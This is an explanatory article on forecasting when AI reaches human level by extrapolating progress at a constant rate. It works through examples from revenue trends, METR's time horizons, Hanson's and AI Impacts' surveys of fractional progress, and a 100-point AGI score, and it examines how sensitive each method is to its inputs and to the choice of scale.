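# Extrapolating AI progress at a constant rate: how the method produces arrival dates and where it is fragile

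## What a constant-rate forecast consists of

Constant-rate extrapolation forecasts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability. The forecaster measures how far AI systems have come, estimates how far they have to go, and assumes that progress will continue at its past speed. Dividing the remaining distance by that speed gives a number of years, and so a date. In the best-known similar case, the semiconductor industry spent decades projecting forward Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI forecasting for the research organisation RAND, lists trend extrapolation alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models built on computing power.

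Every forecast of this kind has four inputs. The scale is the quantity used to measure progress, such as a test score, a year's revenue, or the length of a task. The starting point is the value that the best current systems reach on that scale. The target is the value at which the forecaster will consider the event, often "human-level AI" by some definition, to have happened. The rate is how fast the value has been rising. The date follows from these four by arithmetic, so two forecasters who reach different dates must differ in at least one of them.

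### The two formulas

On a linear scale, where progress adds roughly the same amount each year, the formula is a plain division:

years remaining = (target − starting point) / rate

If the best score on a test is 60 points and has been rising by 10 points a year, it will reach 90 in three years at that rate. Some forecasters have no test score, so they estimate what share of the whole path AI has covered in a known number of years, as the economist Robin Hanson did by asking AI researchers. They then divide the remaining share by the average share covered per year to get the number of years left.

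Many measures of AI grow by multiplication instead. Revenue that triples every year adds more dollars each year than it did the year before, and a rate in dollars per year is out of date almost at once. What stays constant in such a series is the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. A quantity that starts at S and doubles every d years stands at S × 2^(t/d) after t years. Setting this equal to the target and solving for t gives the second formula:

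time remaining = doubling time × log2(target / starting point)

The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings, so log2(8) is 3 because three doublings turn 1 into 8. The second formula is therefore the same as the first, with the remaining distance measured in doublings and the rate in doublings per year. The practical difference is still large, because on an exponential trend the forecaster needs only the ratio of target to starting point, and a big change in that ratio can be a small change in its logarithm.

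### AI revenue as an example

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a short example with public numbers in its December 2025 post *AI Futures Model*. The group reasons that AI can in principle do everything, so its makers could one day earn most of the world's income. It therefore extrapolates the revenue of frontier AI companies until that revenue makes up most of world output. It puts current revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold each year, and sets the target at $100 trillion.

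The target is 5,000 times the starting point, which is 12.3 doublings. A quantity that grows 4.1-fold a year doubles every 0.49 years, so 12.3 doublings take 6.0 years. The AI Futures Project states the date as around the end of 2031. The first row below is the group's own case; the others repeat the arithmetic for lower targets.

| Target (revenue per year) | Multiple of the starting point | Doublings | Years from the end of 2025 | Date |
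|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 5,000 | 12.3 | 6.0 | around the end of 2031 |
| $10 trillion | 500 | 9.0 | 4.4 | spring 2030 |
| $1 trillion | 50 | 5.6 | 2.8 | autumn 2028 |

Each tenfold cut in the target brings the date forward by only about 1.6 years, because a factor of ten is always 3.3 doublings. This matters because nobody knows which row to use. The AI Futures Project itself says it is unclear what revenue would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the notes to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the Alignment Forum version of the same post, describe as AI that can do almost everything. Fast growth reduces the effect of this uncertainty on the date, but the top and bottom rows are still more than three years apart.

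*The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses a different target. It derives a threshold for the automation of remote work from wages. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that can be done from home. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so the global figure would be about $30 trillion, or about $20 trillion after correcting for countries with fewer such jobs. Extrapolating the revenue of Nvidia, the chip maker, to that threshold gives seven to eight years.

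*Here’s an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, assuming it grows tenfold every year. Thresholds from $100 billion to $10 trillion give dates from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. At that growth rate, a hundredfold difference in the threshold moves the date by only two years.

That author also disagrees with the AI Futures Project about which measure to use when the threshold is unknown. The AI Futures Project uses measures of capability instead of revenue, partly because it cannot say how much revenue is enough. The author finds it harder still to say what benchmark score is enough, and prefers revenue because it tracks what AI does in the world. Revenue does have an upper limit that a test score lacks, since AI companies can hardly earn more than the whole economy produces, but this gives only a maximum for the threshold.

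Newer figures show how the choice of rate changes the result of the same calculation. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. You and Bye write that at threefold growth a year, frontier AI would take about six years to reach the size of the present world economy, which means the second half of 2032. That is later than the AI Futures Project's date, despite eight months of record growth, because You and Bye assume a slower rate. Starting from the same $105 billion, revenue would pass $100 trillion in mid-2031 with 4.1-fold annual growth, or around the beginning of 2030 at the 2026 pace, which You and Bye put at 7.5-fold a year. They call their exercise very naive and do not offer it as a forecast.

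### The time horizon

Revenue depends on customers as well as on what AI systems can do, so most recent extrapolations use a more direct measure of ability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes to do it, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR computes it.

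The researchers began with 170 tasks from software engineering and AI research. One of the short tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands), which takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer tasks, making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks while METR recorded their times. They made more than 800 attempts, which totaled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times. For 21 tasks with no such times, the researchers estimated the length.

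Then each AI system tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was a human level of performance. Success falls as tasks get longer, and for each system METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 1 down to near 0, against the logarithm of human task time:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

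t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. With natural logarithms, a fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Because the curve is symmetric, a system with that gap would complete about one in five of the tasks that are five times longer than its 50% horizon.

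A horizon of two hours means that the system's fitted success curve crosses 50% at tasks that take a human two hours. People easily misread the number as how long the system itself works, or as the longest task it can do. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes METR's results, loosely introduces it as the longest task before giving the exact definition. However, OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and still succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours.

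To get a rate, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had grown from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, between eleven and twelve doublings, and the line through all the models gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Other periods and other sets of tasks give different doubling times. The forecaster then puts the doubling time into the second formula, as Kwa and colleagues did to project when a one-month horizon would arrive. With a doubling time of 207 days, each doubling of the target adds 207 days to the forecast, whether from one hour to two or from one month to two.

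### What the method assumes

The formulas always return a number. For the number to mean anything, four things have to hold.

- The scale must be meaningful: a rise on it has to go with a rise in the ability that the forecaster cares about, near the target as well as near the present. Sarma and colleagues call the relation between measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, and general intelligence unclear. Revenue has a particular weakness here. You and Bye expect that it would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow, because more customers would take up the existing ones.
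- The target must have a place on the scale. The AI Futures Project expects that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and on the time-horizon scale that means an infinite horizon. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so the second formula has no date to give. The forecaster has to choose some finite horizon as a stand-in or drop the constant rate in favour of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.
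- The forecaster must have measured the present correctly. Epoch AI's *AI Companies*, a database of revenue and other company figures, relies mainly on company disclosures, executives' statements and press reports. The companies also keep their books differently: when a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment and Anthropic counts the whole, as You and Bye point out. Replacing the AI Futures Project's $20 billion with their $30 billion for about the same moment moves the 2031 date forward by three or four months.
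- The rate must last until the target.

The fourth assumption is the most criticized. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against extrapolating revenue in particular, using software companies and Tesla as examples. If their fastest growth had continued forever, they would one day have made up the whole world economy. Nobody expects this, because people know from evidence other than the revenue trend what will stop that growth. Whether AI revenue will level off likewise depends on what the technology turns out to be able to do, which was the original question.

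The AI Futures Project acknowledges that every earlier fast-growing technology sector has flattened out, but says AI may be an exception because in principle it can do everything. That is a reason to think the ceiling may be very high, but not to expect 4.1-fold growth in each of the next six years, and the arrival date depends on both. You and Bye describe how growth ordinarily slows from threefold to twofold a year, and then to 20 or 30 per cent, as products mature and most potential customers have signed up.

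### Why forecasters use it anyway

One attraction of the method is that its reasoning is easy to inspect. The AI Futures Project argues that a model lets people weigh considerations explicitly instead of "all in our head", and a one-line formula is about as explicit as a model can be. A reader who thinks $100 trillion is far too high can substitute $10 trillion and see how the forecast changes.

The forecast also implies a value for next year, so it can be checked long before the target date. Revenue growing 4.1-fold a year from $30 billion at the start of 2026 would have reached about $75 billion by late August, but You and Bye's figure was $105 billion, well above that. Eight months of data are weak evidence about 2031, but they would have shown if the trend had already broken.

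Another argument for the method is its track record. The AI Futures Project's "best guess" is that quantitative trend extrapolation has done better historically than intuition alone, and Sarma and colleagues write that similar methods did reasonably well in neighbouring fields, citing Moore's law. Neither gives a count of hits and misses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gives an example in favour of intuition in the same post. He says that his intuitive sense of where AI was heading has served him well over the past decade, and that his earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, rested almost entirely on it. When the model and his intuitions conflict, he still mostly goes with the model.

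There is better evidence on a narrower point. A commenter under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2013 study of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues. It compared steady exponential improvement over time with Wright's law, under which costs fall as a power of cumulative production. The two did almost equally well because production often grows exponentially, though Wright's law had a slight edge. This supports simple trends as a class, but the study compared two kinds of trend with each other, not with human judgement.

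## Estimating the share of the path already covered

Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers in 2012 how much of the way to human-level AI their field had covered. He had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and was back at a conference for specialists in probability and AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the areas of AI related to probability, which he knew best, had come 5–10% of the way from their abilities twenty years earlier to human ones. He had noticed no acceleration. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

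Turning such an answer into a date takes one line of algebra. Let T be the number of years observed and f the share of the path covered in them. The average speed is then f/T of the path per year, and the share left is 1 − f, so

years remaining = (1 − f) / (f/T) = T/f − T

If a fraction f of the path was covered in the past T years, the whole path takes T/f years at that speed, including the T years already past. With T = 20, an answer of 10% means 200 years for the whole path and 180 still to go. An answer of 5% means 400 years and 380 to go. Hanson concluded in 2012 that AI had at least a century left, and perhaps a great many centuries. He later estimated two to four centuries before half of AI's subfields reach human level. That range matches the time for the whole path, T/f, at answers of 10% and 5%.

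### The answers Hanson collected

Until 2017, Hanson kept asking this question of experts he met at workshops, talks and private events, about 15 people in all. The table groups the answers he recorded and uses the formula to calculate the years remaining from when each person answered.

| Share covered in 20 years | Subfield (expert, year of the answer) | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Already past human level | Constraint satisfaction (Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016) | 0 |
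| 20% | Natural language processing (Claire Cardie, 2013) | 80 |
| 10% | Knowledge representation (Murray Shanahan, 2012); constraint reasoning (Francesca Rossi, 2015); language (Henry Kautz, 2016) | 180 |
| 5% | Analogical reasoning (Melanie Mitchell, 2012); early human vision (Timothy Meese, 2014); big data analysis (David Kelley, 2015); robotics (Jeff Legault, 2016); no particular subfield (Margaret Boden, 2015) | 380 |
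| Under 1% | Computer-assisted training (Wendy Hall, 2013); robotic grasping (Aaron Dollar, 2014) | more than 1,980 |
| Under 0.5% | Human-understandable explanation (Thore Husfeldt, 2017) | more than 3,980 |

Hanson asked people to judge their field as they had conceived of it twenty years earlier. In hindsight, anyone can pick out areas that progressed a lot, and a survey of those areas would exaggerate how fast the whole field moved.

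Even with that rule, a single percentage can be hard to give. Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, that computers had far surpassed people at finding all the relevant facts, and that deeper question answering still had far to go. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a tabulation by a group that studies how AI may develop, lists Norvig without a number because his answer does not seem to fit the framework. The other experts presumably saw the same uneven progress and averaged over it somehow. They may also have used different units, since "10% of the way" means something quite different if progress is counted in doublings rather than in equal steps.

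AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) extrapolates all of Hanson's answers to a common starting date and gives a median of 372 years from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI), or the year 2392. A 5% answer given in 2012, such as Mitchell's, produces exactly this figure, since it implies 400 years for the whole path, minus the 20 observed and the 8 that had passed by 2020. The 372 is therefore no more precise than the 5%. If the middle answer had been 10%, also given in 2012, the same calculation would have produced 172 years.

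The sample was also chosen unsystematically. In a review of earlier surveys of this kind, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of such selection. Nine of the people Hanson asked gave a view on whether progress was speeding up. Three saw no change, two a slowdown and four an acceleration. All four who saw an acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them placed it in the previous two to five years. In their view, at least, the twenty-year average was already a poor measure of current speed. Another objection to the 372-year estimate is that researchers would have an absurd amount of computing power by then if its growth also continued.

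### What one percentage point does to the date

The spread in the table, from 80 years to several thousand, comes entirely from answers of 20% or less. It is so wide because the derivative of T/f − T with respect to f is −T/f², so the effect of a small change in f grows with the inverse square of f. At f = 5% and T = 20, the estimate falls by 20 / 0.0025 = 8,000 years per whole unit of f, or 80 years per percentage point.

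| Share covered in 20 years | Years remaining | Years removed per extra percentage point | Years remaining if the whole path is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 | 80 | 780 |
| 10% | 180 | 20 | 380 |
| 20% | 80 | 5 | 180 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.8 | 60 |

The slope holds only for small changes, because the curve bends. Going from 5% to 6% removes 67 years, while going from 5% to 4% adds 100. It seems unlikely that anyone can judge a research field's progress that finely. Five of Hanson's named respondents said exactly 5%, and most of the others also gave round numbers, which suggests they were choosing among a few convenient values.

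The same curvature makes averages misleading. If one expert says 5% and another says 10%, their average share is 7.5%, which gives 247 years, but the average of their dates is 280 years. A share near zero implies a date so distant that it can dominate the mean date. AI Impacts sensibly reports medians. When all the experts have observed the same twenty years, the median share gives the median number of years.

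When an expert's estimate of f is high, a given percentage error in it changes the forecast by fewer years but by a larger share of the remaining time. Raising f by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%, shortens a remaining time of 380 years by just under a tenth. Raising it by a tenth from 50% to 55% shortens a remaining time of 20 years by 18%.

### One judgement, two inputs

An expert who estimates that 5% of the path was covered over 20 years implies that 95% remains and that the rate of progress is 0.25% of the path per year. If she raises her estimate to 6%, the remaining distance falls to 94%, which shortens the forecast by four years at the old rate. The rate also rises to 0.3% per year, which shortens the forecast by another 63 years. For small changes in the estimated share f, the fraction of the effect that comes through the remaining distance is f. So at 5%, nearly all of the effect comes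 through the rate, and at 50%, distance and rate contribute equally.

In a fractional-progress forecast, the estimated rate depends on the target, because an expert must decide how long the path is before estimating what share of it the field has covered. In the AI Futures Project's revenue forecasts, by contrast, the forecaster takes the growth rate from past accounts and chooses the target separately, so a badly chosen target does not affect the rate.

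Now suppose that she is right about how much the field has achieved but that the whole path is twice as long as she believes. She should have answered f/2, and the formula becomes 2T/f − T. Call her original estimate of the remaining time R. Since T/f equals R + T, the corrected estimate is

2(R + T) − T = 2R + T

The extra T arises because the time for the whole path doubles, while the time already spent does not. An expert who said 5% and expected 380 years would have to wait 780. One who said 50% and expected 20 years would have to wait 60, three times as long as she thought.

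In this example, researchers were right about how fast the field had moved and wrong only about the length of the path. But correcting the length also halves the speed, measured as a percentage of the path. Whether the mistake is one of distance or rate therefore depends on the units. Estimates of fractional progress are poorly suited to testing the claim that the remaining distance is the most sensitive input, because researchers give one number that determines both the distance and the rate.

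Researchers may underestimate the length of the path. The essay *The AI Progress Paradox* argues, using self-driving cars as an example, that progress on a problem enlarges people's idea of the problem. As AI mastered image recognition, essay writing and the bar exam, people learned how much else "human-level AI" would have to include, so the goal receded almost as fast as the field approached it. If researchers share this error, surveying more of them will not remove it. But they can also overestimate the path's length or underestimate how much progress will speed up. Natural language processing has since advanced much faster than an estimate of 10% or 20% would have implied.

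### The 2016 survey

In 2016, AI Impacts and researchers at Oxford and Yale collected a larger and more systematic set of answers in a survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines the survey population as everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded. Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, and 111 answered the one about fractional progress.

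That question had three reference points, as AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) records. Respondents first named the AI research area they had worked in longest and how many years they had spent there. Then they considered three levels of progress in it:

- A, the level at the time the respondent entered the area;
- B, the level at the time of the survey;
- C, the level that would give AI "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

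Respondents had to say what fraction of the distance from A to C the area had covered so far, f = (B − A) / (C − A). T is the respondent's own time in the area, so it differs from person to person, unlike in Hanson's survey.

AI Impacts left out four answers of 100% or more and used the remaining 107. For each, it computed T/f − T and subtracted four years, so that the result is in years from 2020.

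| Respondents | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |

The same formula puts human-level AI in the 2050s or the 2390s, depending on who is asked. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions, but the results pages, including *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), give no new extrapolation from fractional progress.

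### Why experience matters so much

When AI Impacts compared the two surveys, Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, and suggested restricting the 2016 sample in the same way. The restriction raises the 2016 median from 36 years to 142, which explains part of the gap but leaves a large part unexplained. For someone with exactly 20 years in an area, 142 years from 2020 corresponds to an answer of about 12%, compared with the 5% typical of Hanson's respondents. The restricted group had eight people, so a few different answers could have moved its median by decades. The two samples also covered different work, since the 2016 survey reached only machine learning researchers and included nobody from analogical reasoning or knowledge representation.

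AI Impacts offers two possible explanations for the effect of experience in the 2016 survey. Most of the progress may have come recently, so a newcomer's few years would all be fast ones, while a veteran's average would include earlier, slower years. Or less experienced researchers may overestimate the significance of recent progress. The same survey gives the first explanation some support, because 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and Grace and colleagues report that only 10% said it had been faster in the first half.

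If progress has sped up and will stay fast, the newcomers' short estimates are closer to the truth, and may even be too long if the acceleration continues. If newcomers exaggerate, or if the recent burst will not last, the veterans' estimates are more reliable.

An example shows how much acceleration can explain. A researcher with five years in an area who answers 15% gets the newcomers' median of 24 years. One with twenty years who answers 12% gets about 143, close to the veterans' median. If both worked in the same area and it had progressed at a constant rate, the veteran's 12% would imply about 3% for the newcomer. Acceleration would raise that figure, but not to 15%. The newcomer cannot have seen a larger share of the path to the same goal than the veteran has, unless the field has at some point gone backwards.

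These two people are only illustrations, because each median covers researchers with many different lengths of service. If the newcomer had worked in the field for three years instead of five, an answer of just under 10% would give the same 24 years, and she and the veteran could then both be right if progress had accelerated. But the acceleration would have to be extreme, with nearly four fifths of two decades' progress made in the last three years. It seems more likely that the groups also differ in judgement or in the areas they work in.

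Differences between areas could easily matter, because the 2016 question lacks Hanson's rule about judging a field as people defined it twenty years earlier. That rule was meant to prevent respondents from choosing a fast-moving part of AI. Researchers tend to join areas that are doing well, and new areas often form around a recent success. For example, respondents named "deep learning" as one area, and someone who entered it in 2012 and judged it by its own short history was choosing a fast-moving part of AI.

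### Does human-level AI arrive with the median subfield?

Every figure so far is for a single subfield. To forecast AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. About half of the subfields would then still be below human level. Whether one would call the result human-level AI depends on which subfields those are.

AI Impacts gives two reasons to doubt the median. A small number of subfields might reach human level early and be enough for people to call the result general AI, which would make the median too late. Or some necessary subfields may not exist yet, so that no survey of present researchers can include them and the median may be too early. Hanson thought broad human-level AI probably needs human-level ability in most subfields, so he expected it to take longer than the two to four centuries he gave for half of them.

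The answers Hanson collected show how much the estimate depends on this choice. The median answer implies about 380 years. If AI must reach human level in every subfield, the slowest one sets the date, and Husfeldt's answer of under 0.5% implies more than 3,980 years. If constraint satisfaction alone were sufficient, human-level AI would have arrived before Hanson began his survey. No one would defend that last reading, but it shows that using the median is a convention. A forecaster who prefers another point in the ranking needs an argument about how the abilities fit together, which the survey answers do not supply.

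The calculation also takes the median over respondents, although it is supposed to find when half of the subfields will have arrived. Popular subfields therefore get more weight, and one with ten researchers in the sample counts ten times. AI Impacts also excluded answers of 100% or more because it wanted to know about the progress still to come. This causes a smaller mismatch, since subfields that have already arrived should count towards the half. Counting them as zero years would make the median earlier, but not by much, because there were only four such answers out of 111.

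One might hope to avoid the problem by asking about machine learning as a whole. AI Impacts separated respondents who had named a broad area, such as "machine learning" or "deep learning", from those who had named a narrow one, such as robotics. The broad answers gave a median of 32 years from 2020 and the narrow ones 44. (AI Impacts counts 69 broad and 70 narrow answers, which is more than the 107 it used, so either some people are in both groups or one of the counts is wrong.)

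As AI Impacts remarks, one would expect the reverse. If human-level machine learning includes human-level performance in each of its parts, the whole cannot arrive before the parts. Perhaps people who work on a narrow problem see more of its difficulties, or perhaps those who named broad areas had something less demanding in mind. Either way, point C does not mark the same level for everyone, and a modest disagreement about C becomes a 12-year difference in T/f − T.

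### Agreement with the direct forecasts

One other result from the 2016 survey appears to support the 36-year median. The survey also asked researchers directly when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance within 40 years of the survey, or 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts notes that this exactly matches the figure from fractional progress.

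The two methods give the same year for different events, so their agreement does not confirm the date. Point C requires only roughly human ability at the tasks of one research area, while high-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If researchers had answered both questions consistently, the direct date would probably be later.

The direct forecasts also varied widely with the wording. The 40-year figure came from respondents whom AI Impacts asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%. AI Impacts reports that others, asked for the probability in particular years, gave a median of only 30% for 40 years ahead. Respondents asked about automating occupations instead of tasks put the 50% point for all human labour at 90 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found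 a similar gap in 2023, when respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. An extrapolation anywhere between a few decades and a century would therefore have been close to one of these direct forecasts.

The two figures also came from the same group of people. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the direct forecasts in part one of seven and the question about fractional progress in part four. Respondents had therefore already forecast when machines would match people, in tasks or in occupations, before they estimated how far their own area had come. Some may have chosen a percentage that fitted their forecast. The survey cannot show whether they did, but independent confirmation would need people who had not just made a forecast.

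Comparing answers by seniority is a better test of whether the two questions measure the same belief. The extrapolated median rises from 24 years for people with under ten years in their area to 86 for those with ten or more. Grace and colleagues found no detectable relation between the direct forecasts and seniority, which they counted from the start of a researcher's PhD. If the direct forecasts reflected the same judgement as the extrapolation, they should rise with experience too. The median respondent was six years into their career. In a sample of people with ten or more years in their area, the direct forecast would probably have stayed near 40 years while the extrapolation more than doubled, and the exact agreement would have disappeared.

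## The scale on which distance is measured

Hanson's experts typically answered that 5–10% of the path had been covered in twenty years. Extrapolating from such an answer only makes sense if each percent of the path is the same amount of progress. The experts had no scale for measuring this, so each had to decide alone what one percent meant.

### Interval scales

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example, since the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so Fahrenheit readings (1.8 × Celsius + 32) carry the same information, and a constant-rate forecast gives the same arrival date on either scale. If every reading is multiplied by a and increased by b, subtracting the starting point from the target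 cancels b, and dividing by the rate cancels a.

Many scales don't measure how far apart two values are. An ordinal scale gives only their order, just as the finishing places in a race don't show whether the winner beat the runner-up by a second or by an hour. Any other set of numbers that keeps the same order is equally valid, but switching to it can change a forecast a great deal.

Suppose the best AI system scores 20 points on a test where human level is 100, and its successors in the next three years score 30, 40 and 50. The second row below squares each original score and divides by 100. The third row takes the square root of each original score and multiplies by 10. Both rescalings keep 0 at 0, 100 at 100 and the systems in the same order.

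| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Target | Years remaining after year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 5.0 |
| Squared | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 100 | 10.7 |
| Square root | 45 | 55 | 63 | 71 | 100 | 3.4 |

Progress across the same four systems is steady on the original scale, accelerates on the squared scale and slows on the square-root scale. The last column estimates the time left by dividing the remaining distance by the average rate over the three years. Squaring stretches the top of the scale, so past progress looks slower and the remaining distance looks longer. Taking the square root compresses the top and has the opposite effect.

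A forecaster who has only the squared scores can still see that the yearly gains were 5, 7 and 9 points. If she assumes the gains keep growing by 2 points a year, the next five are 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19, which takes the score from 25 to exactly 100 in five years. The choice of scale causes an error when she assumes a constant rate on a scale where the rate was not constant. This made-up series follows a simple rule, but real scores are few and noisy, and often several curves fit them about equally well.

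A forecaster can rescale any rising series so that its past scores fall on a straight line, for instance by using each system's release year as its score. That scale is useless for forecasting, because she would already need to know the release year of human-level AI to place it on the scale. A straight line through past data is therefore only weak evidence that the steps are equal all the way to the target. She needs some other reason to believe they are, such as knowledge of what drives the growth.

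### A dollar at 10% interest

Critics of Hanson's forecast use an investment to illustrate the problem. One dollar that grows 10% a year takes log(10,000,000,000) / log(1.1), or about 241 years, to become $10 billion. They ask when the investor should say that she is 10% of the way there.

She might say so after 217 years, when she has $1 billion, a tenth of the money. Multiplying by ten, she would expect to need 2,174 years in total, nine times the actual figure. She would expect to wait another 1,957 years when only 24 remain, so her estimate of the remaining time is 81 times too high.

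Measuring the distance in logarithms avoids the mistake. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten multiplications by ten, so the investor is 10% of the way when she has $10. She reaches $10 after about 24 years, and multiplying that by ten gives the correct total of about 240 years.

The investor can measure her progress on a logarithmic scale because she knows her money compounds. Someone who puts $1,000 a year in a drawer should count in dollars, since a logarithmic scale would badly mislead them. We don't have the equivalent knowledge about how AI progress accumulates, and an expert who says "10%" may never have considered whether that is more like a tenth of the dollars or a tenth of the doublings.

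### Progress that comes mostly at the end

The critics have a reason to think that the experts' percentages behave more like dollars than like logarithms. In the twenty years that Hanson's experts looked back on, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold, so assuming that progress will continue as before partly means assuming that computing power will too. The critics work out what this implies for the 372 years that AI Impacts derived from Hanson's answers. They assume that the world economy grows 3.5% a year, which multiplies the money available for the largest training run by about 10^5, and that the price of computation falls tenfold every 7.7 years, which multiplies what each dollar buys by about 10^48. Their baseline, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, needed about 10^23 operations to train, so its successor in the 2390s would get about 10^76.

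The critics estimate that 10^76 operations is vastly more computation than evolution used to produce human intelligence, so they reject the figure. They conclude that the share of the path that experts judge to be covered will rise faster as resources grow, with most of the rise in the last few multiplications of computing power. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that computing power is what holds AI back. If researchers would not know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computers, then the figure is strange but not absurd.

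Hanson seems to accept part of this. He has argued that better algorithms depend on better hardware, and he has measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy. At one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries contain twenty doublings. He then imagines that software copies of human brains arrive after ten doublings and that the economy starts doubling every month. The remaining ten doublings would take ten months instead of 150 years. He holds progress per doubling of the economy constant, but progress per year can change enormously.

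The critics' other argument compares chimpanzees with humans. Human brains are less than ten times the size of chimpanzee brains, but the difference in ability is enormous. Most judges would probably rate an AI system with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level. But by the time chimpanzees appeared, more than 99% of the time evolution took to reach humans had passed, and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had occurred.

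Suppose the judges gave the chimpanzee 50%. An observer who extrapolated at a constant rate would expect the second half to take as long as the first, and would overestimate its length by a factor of about a hundred. So on at least one path to human intelligence, judged progress came almost entirely at the end, and an expert's "10%" is compatible with a short remaining time.

The example does not show that AI is on such a path. Evolution was not trying to produce intelligence, so the share of its history that passed before chimpanzees appeared is weak evidence of how much of the difficulty had been overcome by then. No panel of judges has rated a chimpanzee, and the rating would depend on which abilities the judges cared about. Present AI systems also have very different abilities from chimpanzees, since they write essays well but are poor at remembering what happened a week ago. Even a forecaster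 who is convinced that progress comes late can conclude only that a constant rate gives too late a date. To work out how much too late, she would have to know how judged progress depends on computing power, or whatever else drives it, and where AI is now on that curve.

### A score out of 100

A test might measure distance better than the experts' impressions do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

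Each broad ability is divided into narrower ones with their own points. Within on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction is worth four points and planning is worth one. An AI system earns points for long-term memory storage if it can, for example, summarise the end of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. People grade the systems by hand against descriptions of the tasks, so two graders may reach different totals.

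GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues do not extrapolate from these scores, but the calculation is simple. The score rose 30 points in 29 months. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take just under 42 months, and the score would reach 100% around January 2029.

The date assumes that points are equal steps, but they are not equal in any obvious sense. Planning is worth one point, and a sample task is working out a 14-day trip to three cities with limited flights. A sample task for one point in speed is drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and write that other weights could be reasonable. The same extrapolation would give November 2029 if memory storage counted for twice as much as each of the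 other abilities, and spring 2028 if it did not count at all.

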